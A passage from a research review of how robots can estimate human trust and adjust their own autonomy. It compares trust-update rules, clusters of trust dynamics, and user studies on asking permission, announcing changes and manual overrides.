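| Rejections in a row | Probability that the robot has broken | Probability that the person approves the next action |
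|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 89% |
| 2 | 10% | 81% |
| 3 | 53% | 43% |
| 4 | 92% | 7% |

If an error is as bad as asking five questions, the robot should act alone only while the chance of approval is above 80%. It should therefore start asking after the third rejection. By this standard, the proportional rule reacts slightly too soon and the Beta model with 200 approvals reacts far too late. If breakdowns were more common or errors were worse, the robot should start asking sooner.

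All these results depend on the chosen parameters. If the fixed penalty were 0.10 and the proportional rule moved the estimate only 10% of the way to 0, both rules would need six rejections to fall below 0.5, almost as many as the Beta model needs after 20 approvals. A long record slows the Beta model down whatever its weights. With a failure weight of 10, it would need three rejections after 20 approvals but 21 after 200. That weight would also make the estimate for a robot with a 90% approval rate settle at only 0.47.

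Discounting old evidence limits how much a long run of approvals slows the model's reaction to errors. If the model keeps 98% of past evidence at each new event, it needs 6 rejections after 20 approvals and 15 after 200. If it keeps 90%, it needs 3 in both cases, the same as the fixed-step rule.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) tests several discounts, which set how much older evidence loses weight, though it does so in repeated negotiations between language models. Each honest agent scored how far it could trust the others, and the researchers recalculated these scores from the logs using each discount.

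| Share of old evidence kept after each episode | Adversaries detected | Agents misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| 70% | 89.8% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 91.0% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 89.8% | 2.0% |

Moderate forgetting did best, but it beat no forgetting by only 1.2 percentage points. The best amount of forgetting for a household robot could easily be different, because it depends on how often the robot's competence changes and how much of the feedback is stray.

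A fixed discount on old evidence also has to work both when the robot performs steadily and when its gripper suddenly fails. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) proposes a discount for software agents that adjusts to how much an agent's behaviour changes. A household robot could similarly keep nearly all its old evidence while approvals are steady and discount it faster when recent feedback differs from earlier feedback. It would still need several rejections to distinguish a breakdown from a few chance failures.

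### When people revise their trust

Updating a trust estimate faster than the person's trust changes does not make it more accurate. In the slider study by Dekarske and colleagues, described earlier, people revised their ratings after only about a quarter of the robot arm's placements, mostly at the end of a set of four.

Participants also tended to wait for the result before rating it. In the first three placements of a set, the chance of a rating at any given moment was about seven times higher after the arm had put the object down than before. In the last placement, it was ten times higher. Whether the placement was correct made little difference to the timing. Part of this pattern comes from the study design, since participants had only about ten seconds to rate each of the first three placements before the next began, but as long as they wanted after the last.

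The average changes reported earlier were +16.3 points with the flawless control program and −14.7 with the one that misplaced half of its objects. It is tempting to treat 14.7 points as the effect of a single failure, but that average includes ratings made after correct placements. The figure also has three other problems:

- One movement of the slider could express a person's reaction to several placements.
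- The average leaves out every placement after which the person did not touch the slider. If all of those counted as no change, and each program made half of the placements, the averages would shrink to about +4 and −4 points.
- The slider stayed where the person had left it, even when the program changed between sets.

The last point matters most. The screen showed which program was running, and earlier work by two of the researchers had found that people keep separate opinions of such programs. Someone who trusts the reliable program at 80 and the faulty one at 50 would move the slider by 30 points each time the program changes, even though their trust in each program stays the same.

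The adjustments also varied widely, with standard deviations of 32 and 33 points, about twice the averages. If the adjustments were roughly normally distributed, about a third of those made with the faulty program were upwards.

Measuring the effect of a single failure requires trust ratings from just before and just after it. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* reports both for two construction tasks. In the first, material delivery, trust fell by 19.5 points, as reported earlier, to 57.0, then rose to 65.6 after the robot apologized and showed a sad face. In the second task, where the robot gathered information, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 and recovered to 61.0. The robot regained 44% of the lost trust in the first task and about 34% in the second, without completing any further work.

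What a robot says can therefore speed up recovery, but none of the three rules includes this. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people played a firefighting game with a robot that at one point declined to help. Trust recovered better over time if the robot had explained its refusal, though the game ended too soon to show whether trust without an explanation would eventually have caught up. Repair also seems to have limits. Kalluri cites an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the strategies tested (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) fully restored a robot's trustworthiness after three violations.

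Trust can even recover while the errors continue. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people rated a bathing-assistance robot three times. Their ratings of its reliability and technical competence fell after it started making mistakes, then returned almost to their original level by the third round, although the mistakes continued. The researchers are unsure why, but suggest that people may have found these errors minor. Under all three rules, a steady rate of rejections would keep the robot's trust estimate down. The estimate would follow the rebound only if people also stopped objecting to the mistakes, and it would then rise even though the robot had not become more competent.

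### Three types of trust dynamics

People differ in how their trust changes, so a rule that reacts at the right speed for one person may be wrong for another. Guo and Yang found three types among the 39 participants in their drone study:

- "Bayesian decision makers" adjust their trust to the drones' performance and gradually settle down, much as the Beta model predicts
- "oscillators" have trust that keeps swinging
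- "disbelievers" have low trust throughout

The researchers used a clustering algorithm to find the types, grouping people by their average trust and how far it departs from the model's predictions.

In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) found the same types among 45 people who searched 100 simulated houses. A drone advised them at each house whether to send in an armoured robot first, which was safer but slower. The model's accuracy varied between the types, and Bhat and colleagues concluded that each type needs its own model.

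In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang repeated the analysis with 130 people and a threat detector that was right only 62% to 70% of the time. They reported the average Beta parameters for each type. The table adds the starting trust, calculated from these averages.

| Type | People | Starting counts, good / bad | Starting trust | Success weight | Failure weight |
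|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 232 / 128 | 0.64 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 72 / 335 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 6.48 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 3.8 / 3.5 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Everyone | 130 | 177 / 155 | 0.53 | 1.64 | 2.57 |

The parameters for everyone together describe none of the types well. They overestimate the starting trust of disbelievers by 0.36 and underestimate that of Bayesian decision makers by 0.11. They also imply that a failure counts about 1.6 times as much as a success. For disbelievers the ratio is 15, and for Bayesian decision makers failures count slightly less than successes. (A failure still moves the latter group's trust more at first, because trust of 0.64 has further to fall than to rise.)

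Most of these people also adjusted their trust far more slowly than the Beta model in the worked example. With the average parameters for Bayesian decision makers, after 20 successes it would take 79 failures in a row for trust to fall below 0.5. That is not a realistic prediction for someone whose robot has plainly broken. The detector's reliability never changed during the experiment, so the fitted values describe how people respond to scattered errors. A few people with very large counts may also have pulled up the averages.

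The fitted weights for oscillators are close to zero, which means the model captured almost no connection between their trust and the detector's performance, so oscillators are not simply people who react quickly. The model's typical error for them was 0.243, about four times as large as for the other types. Faster updating would probably not help much, because the model leaves out whatever was driving their trust. It might be better for a robot to ask these people directly what it may do alone.

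Disbelievers should be easier to recognise. They checked the detector's advice against the images in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for Bayesian decision makers, and their low trust would also show in a few early ratings. Chung and Yang tried to predict the types from personal characteristics, including extraversion, neuroticism and expectations of automation. Their decision tree was right 70% of the time. Always guessing "Bayesian decision maker" would also have been right for 70% of the 130 participants, but it would never have identified the other types.

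The three types may be regions of a continuum. A clustering algorithm divides people into groups whether or not there are clear gaps between them, and the groups depend on which measurements it uses. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* grouped people by how quickly they responded to good and bad performance, which produced the different division described earlier, in which a third lost trust faster than they gained it. That label may not describe them accurately, because in the model fitted to this group, better performance slightly lowers trust instead of raising it slowly. Chung and Yang also cite two other teams that each found two groups. All these studies found that people vary too much for one set of parameters, so a robot should use a population average only until it has some evidence about its user.

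### Few direct comparisons

The calculations above show how the rules behave, but only a test on the same people or the same data can show which one tracks trust best. Vinanzi and colleagues found only two such tests among the 101 papers they reviewed. Rishwaraj and Ponnambalam tested a method for evaluating trust against three others in 2017, and Xu and Dudek compared OPTIMo with regression models in 2015. Most of the other papers compared a robot that used a trust model with the same robot without one, which can show that the model is useful but not that it is better than a simpler one. The review also found no agreement on what to measure.

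The count of two is slightly too low because it leaves out Guo and Yang's paper, which is among the 101 and compares the Beta model with Lee and Moray's time-series model and a modified OPTIMo. Still, three comparisons in 101 papers are very few. Guo and Yang's data also can't show much about how fast the models react, because the drones' reliability stayed constant.

In *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated teams of people, drones and ground vehicles in a search-and-rescue mission and compared seven ways of handling trust. One ignored trust, and five used earlier trust models, including versions of OPTIMo and Guo and Yang's model. The seventh was their own expectation-confirmation model, in which trust rises when a robot does better than expected and falls when it does worse. For example, if a robot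 expected to score 0.7 scores 0.9, the difference of 0.2 raises trust, whereas a score of 0.7 would not.

The table gives the share of tasks that each team completed, averaged over 50 runs.

| Trust model | 2 people, 2 robots | 5 people, 5 robots | 10 people, 10 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 41% | 62% |
| Five earlier models | 19–20% | 39–41% | 60–64% |
| Expectation-confirmation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

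Two features that the other models lacked could each explain the expectation-confirmation model's perfect scores and large apparent lead, regardless of how it updates trust. Its agents could refuse a task if their trust or skill was too low, if a teammate was much better suited, or if switching tasks would take too much effort. They also became more skilled after each success. The trust update is not especially fast. With the paper's example settings, and ignoring a boost for consistent success, it would take at least seven failures for trust to fall from 0.94 to below 0.5.

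In the largest teams, agents using the model with perfect scores travelled more than six times as far as the others and had a collision rate of about 43, compared with at most 14 for any other model. The reported completion times are puzzling, because tasks in these teams took an average of 0.32 seconds although the simulation moved in one-second steps.

The five earlier models are more informative about robots that adjust their autonomy. They differed from one another in how fast teams finished tasks, with OPTIMo's version the quickest in every team, but teams using them completed almost the same number of tasks as the no-trust baseline. Each simulated agent learned by trial and error whether to move, work or wait, and its trust level was one of four inputs it could use. A learning agent can ignore an input that doesn't help it, so adding a trust estimate achieves little unless a rule makes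 good use of it. The refusal rule in the winning model may have mattered more than the trust estimate behind it.

The simulation does not show which model best follows a person's trust, because it involved no real people and did not measure whether the simulated trust was accurate. It also did not vary how much a robot does without approval. There may also be a mistake in the version of Guo and Yang's model used for comparison. In the equations Obi and colleagues print, a success raises the bad count and a failure leaves it unchanged. If the software did the same, the comparison was unfair to that model.

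A fairer test would give every model the same refusal rules and ability to learn skills. To compare responsiveness, it would also need real people to rate their trust as the robot's competence drops partway through the test and later recovers.

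## Do people accept robots that change their own autonomy?

Studies need to measure acceptance separately from trust and performance, because a person can trust a robot and work well with it yet prefer a different one. All of Li and Zhang's participants preferred the adaptive robots, but those robots did more than adjust their autonomy. Most of the other evidence comes from robots and software that adjust to something other than trust, such as workload, or that do not adjust at all.

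### Robots that adjust during a task

*Collabor-Action!* (Bezerra, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied a robot that acts less autonomously than it could. This "performative autonomy" is meant to keep people aware of the situation without adding much to their mental workload. Under the plan in Colorado School of Mines' *Adaptive Model of Robot Performative Autonomy*, the robot asks questions when it predicts that the person's awareness is low and carries on without asking when it predicts that awareness is high.

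The researchers built an online game in which people managed resources with a robot while doing a memory task. They used data from 120 people to train a rule for changing the robot's level of autonomy, then compared it with a hand-written rule in a second experiment, also with 120 people. The hand-written rule scores awareness and workload from 0 to 3. Autonomy is high if either score is 3, medium if the higher score is 2, and low otherwise. This makes sense because an aware person doesn't need the questions and a busy person has no time for them. The learned rule is less orderly, because a one-point change in either score can switch the robot from high autonomy to low.

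Bezerra and colleagues found strong evidence that workload affected awareness, with the data about 28 times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none. The robot's communication style affected how long the task took but probably not trust, because the data were almost eight times as likely without an effect on trust as with one.

Participants' comments varied more than their trust did. Some wanted the robot to do more on its own, while others wanted to make more of the decisions, such as which colour to collect. Many found its messages helpful but wanted to control how often it sent them. Some found the hand-written rule confusing, although it fits into a sentence. Even a simple rule can seem arbitrary to someone who can't see the scores behind it, and so could a trust estimate. Bezerra and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to set the autonomy level themselves, but this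 is a hypothesis drawn from the comments.

Frequent adjustment can also add to people's work. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (Singh, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), 19 people tracked a target, watched gauges, managed fuel and answered radio messages at the same time. Software could take over one of these tasks at a time. One version of the software followed a fixed rule, another had learned from earlier users, and a third started from the second but kept learning from the current user.

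People's trust in the version that kept learning averaged 3.20 out of 5, compared with 3.54 for the version that had stopped learning and 3.04 for the fixed rule. They also found it the most effortful to work with, at 2.99 out of 5, compared with 2.38 and 2.71 respectively. They missed fewer radio messages with it but more gauge failures. Each participant used the fixed rule and only one of the learned versions, so the comparison between the learned versions is based on roughly ten people each. Still, the results suggest that personalising a robot's behaviour during use doesn't automatically make it easier to work with.

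### Who should make the change

In *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025), 27 people each assembled four gearboxes with a robot arm. For some, the arm slowed down as they came closer. Others chose among three speeds with buttons, and the rest worked with the arm at a fixed speed. The experiment is useful because it compares changes made by the robot with changes made by the person, although speed is not a level of autonomy.

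| | Fixed speed | Robot sets speed | Person sets speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| Absorption in the work, average rating | 4.7 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Demands of the task, average rating | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Robot's time per gearbox | 446 seconds | 320 seconds | 381 seconds |

Compared with the fixed-speed group, people who set the robot's speed themselves felt significantly freer to make decisions, and people whose robot set its own speed felt that the workplace suited them better. Satisfaction with the collaboration did not differ significantly between the groups, even though the self-adjusting robot finished 28% sooner than the fixed one. Much of that time advantage came from the study design, which kept the fixed robot at 65% of full speed and let the others go faster.

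Manual control took little effort in the long run. On the first gearbox, people who set the speed rated the demands at 3.1, compared with 2.0 for the fixed-speed group. By the fourth, the ratings had fallen to 1.7 and 1.4, respectively. On average, people changed the speed only about once, and most soon chose full speed. A household robot's owner might set its autonomy level in the first week and then leave it alone.

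How much control people want also depends on the chore. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people aged 18 to 34 to imagine using four household robots. For each robot, participants rated their sense of agency, which is their feeling of control over their actions and the consequences. The table gives the ratings that the researchers' fitted model predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5.

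| Robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user operates it by remote control | 3.4 |
| It acts alone, as the user has taught it | 2.5 |
| It acts alone, as the manufacturer has programmed it | 1.5 |
| A hired professional operates it by remote control | 1.4 |

Involving an outsider lowered the sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy did. If the user trusts the professional, the bottom figure rises to 2.6.

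A stronger sense of agency did not always make a robot more acceptable. For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants preferred the two robots that act alone and most often ranked the remote-controlled ones last, including the one they would operate themselves. For fetching medicine or making a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly ranked the robot they would operate first and the manufacturer's autonomous robot last. This supports the earlier suggestion of setting separate levels of autonomy for separate chores. But participants only read descriptions of the robots, and none of the four robots changed its own autonomy.

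### Asking first and showing what comes next

Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, tested what happens when a robot's task conflicts with a person's wishes. Twenty people solved puzzles inside a line of red tape that the researchers had told them no robot should cross. The humanoid robot Pepper had to come closer to scan their answers. It either asked permission to cross or crossed without asking, and it either explained itself or did not. Each person experienced all four combinations while an experimenter controlled the robot.

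People trusted the robot significantly more when it asked permission to cross (p < 0.001). Explanations made no significant difference (p = 0.49), whether or not the robot had asked. This may be partly because the robot, when it crossed without permission, explained itself only afterward. One participant said in an interview that the explanation should come before the robot crosses or not at all. By contrast, some explanations in the medicine-delivery game described earlier did seem to restore trust.

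In the household robot's terms, Welzel and colleagues compared level 2, where the robot asks, with something close to level 4, where it acts and reports. They did not test level 3, where it announces the action and leaves time for a veto, but two participants said a similar warning at the line would have helped, even if the robot had then crossed it. The results may also exaggerate the benefit of asking, because a robot that crossed without permission broke a rule as well as making its own decision.

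A robot can also show what it is about to do without asking anything. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, had 25 people steer a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. The robot could reveal its guesses in four ways:

- a box on a screen around the object it thought most likely
- boxes around all the candidates, with its confidence in each
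- a spoken name for the most likely object
- spoken names and confidence levels for the likelier objects

All four formats helped people and the robot settle on the same object, both when they put groceries on shelves and when they sorted recycling from a cluttered table. Only the single box in the sorting task raised trust significantly, from an average of 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. In the shelving task, average trust rose almost as much with the single box, from 4.40 to 5.28, so its effect may differ less between the two tasks than the significance tests suggest.

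Preferences followed a different pattern and depended on the task. For shelving, 13 of the 25 participants preferred the display with all the candidates and 6 preferred the single box. For sorting, 4 preferred all the candidates and 12 preferred the single box. A designer could not choose between the formats from the coordination results, and choosing by trust alone would mean missing the most popular display for shelving. In both tasks, 22 participants preferred some display or spoken message to none.

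In *Control Without Control* (2026), people who used an assistive robot could tell from its movements that it was adapting to them, although nobody had told them. One liked the adaptive version because it was faster, and another because it moved more slowly. Users of a feeding robot could feel in control without giving commands, but errors such as offering a bite too early weakened that feeling.

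### The cost of correcting a system

Giving a robot feedback may itself change how much people trust it. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) tested this with 153 people who checked what they believed was software for finding faces in photographs. The researchers had prepared all the answers. Each participant judged 90 images, 18 of which contained errors. Some also had to correct each error by drawing or deleting boxes, and were told that the software would learn from this. The rest only marked answers as right or wrong.

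The software's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds for some people in each group. For others, it fell from 90% to 70% or stayed at 80%. People who made corrections trusted the software less and thought it less accurate, whether it improved or not. They could notice improvement, so a failure to see it doesn't explain the result. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the work of correcting errors made the errors more memorable.

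The difference in trust was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation. It may reflect irritation, because only the people who made corrections had to wait 45 seconds between rounds while the software supposedly updated. They also had to make the corrections, whereas the owner of a household robot could ignore a misplaced mug.

This result seems compatible with the higher trust in a robot that asks permission, because the two requests are quite different. Pepper asked for a decision that people could give in one word before it acted, whereas the face-finding software made people repair its mistakes. A household robot that asks "Shall I take this?" should therefore lose less trust than one that makes its owner put the mug back and explain why. Frequent questions would still be a burden.

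A robot can also learn from choices that people make anyway. For *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) had 24 students complete three 40-site missions in a search game like the one in their 2022 study of trust types. A robot adviser again recommended when to use the slower but safer armoured robot. The adviser could learn from each student's choices how much that student valued safety over speed.

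| | Does not learn priorities | Learns priorities but keeps its own | Learns and adopts priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Intention to rely on the adviser, out of 7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance, out of 100 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Adopting the student's priorities significantly raised trust, intended reliance and agreement, and lowered workload. An adviser that learned the priorities but used them only to predict the student's trust and choices brought almost no improvement. This suggests that knowing a person better gains little trust unless it changes what the robot does.

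The differences in team performance were not significant. Students had enough information to decide for themselves, and the adviser that adopted their priorities may have recommended what they would have done anyway. Such agreement can make a robot pleasant to work with without making it more competent. Even the best version scored below 4, the midpoint of the scale for intended reliance, so being more acceptable did not mean that most people were keen to rely on it.

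### What the studies measured

The studies used different measures for acceptance, trust and performance, and some left out acceptance altogether.

| Study | Acceptance | Trust | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bezerra and colleagues | Comments | Participants' ratings | Completion time |
| Singh and colleagues | Not measured | Ratings during and after the session | Scores on four tasks |
| *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* | Satisfaction with the collaboration | Questionnaire before and after | Robot's time per gearbox |
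| Yang and colleagues | Ranking of four robots for each chore | Comments about outside operators | Not measured |
| Welzel and colleagues | Not measured | Average of six ratings | Not measured |
| Belsare and colleagues | Choice of favourite format | One rating per format | How often the robot's guess was right |
| Honeycutt and colleagues | Not measured | Average of three ratings | Fixed by the researchers |
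| Bhat and colleagues | Intention to rely on the adviser | Slider and questionnaire | Health and time left |

Only Yang et al. and Belsare et al. asked people to choose between alternatives, and neither offered a robot that changes its own level of autonomy. None of the eight studies adjusted a robot's autonomy based on an estimate of trust.

Six of the studies had fewer than 30 participants, many of them students or university staff. Singh and colleagues' participants spent about two hours with the software, and Honeycutt and colleagues' about 14 minutes. Nobody lived with a robot long enough to get tired of its questions or stop noticing its announcements. The dangers were imaginary or mild, such as a simulated threat or a robot crossing a line of tape. People may want more control when a real child's allergy is at stake.

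Few experiments vary only the way a system learns. Singh and colleagues came close by comparing a version that kept learning with one that had stopped. None of the studies gave people the same robot with different rules for updating trust, such as fixed steps and a Beta model, so it is unknown whether people would notice the difference or prefer one rule.

### Announcing changes and leaving an override

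None of these studies compared an announced change of level with the same change made silently, so the case for announcements is indirect, and it is stronger for some changes than for others. When the household robot moves from level 2 to level 3, a person who expects a question sees it reach for a mug instead, much as Pepper crossed the line without asking. A short notice before the robot first acts unasked seems sensible, for example "I'll start clearing mugs without asking. Say stop if you'd rather I didn't." Moving down a level needs less notice, because the person will hear the robot start to ask. Small, gradual adjustments, such as slowing down near someone, may need none.

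The notice should probably be brief, since Belsare and colleagues found that naming one likely object helped coordination about as much as listing every candidate. People may not always take it in. In the gearbox study, participants were told in advance how the robot would behave, yet 4 of the 31 recruits were excluded because they failed a later check of whether they knew how its speed changed.

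The evidence for a manual override is somewhat better, though no study compared otherwise identical robots with and without one. People trusted Pepper more when they could refuse it, and two of Li and Zhang's participants wanted an override. Honeycutt and colleagues cite an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output. In Yang and colleagues' survey, the robot that learned from its user also came with a controller for taking over, while the description of the manufacturer's robot mentioned only an on-off switch. Some of the apparent benefit of teaching a robot may therefore have come from the override.

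The household robot could let its owner set a maximum autonomy level for each chore and adjust its own autonomy only within that limit. This would help someone who always wants the robot to ask about wine glasses, since a stop command handles only one bad action. The gearbox results suggest that people would rarely need to change this setting. The robot shouldn't treat either a limit or a takeover as proof of low trust.
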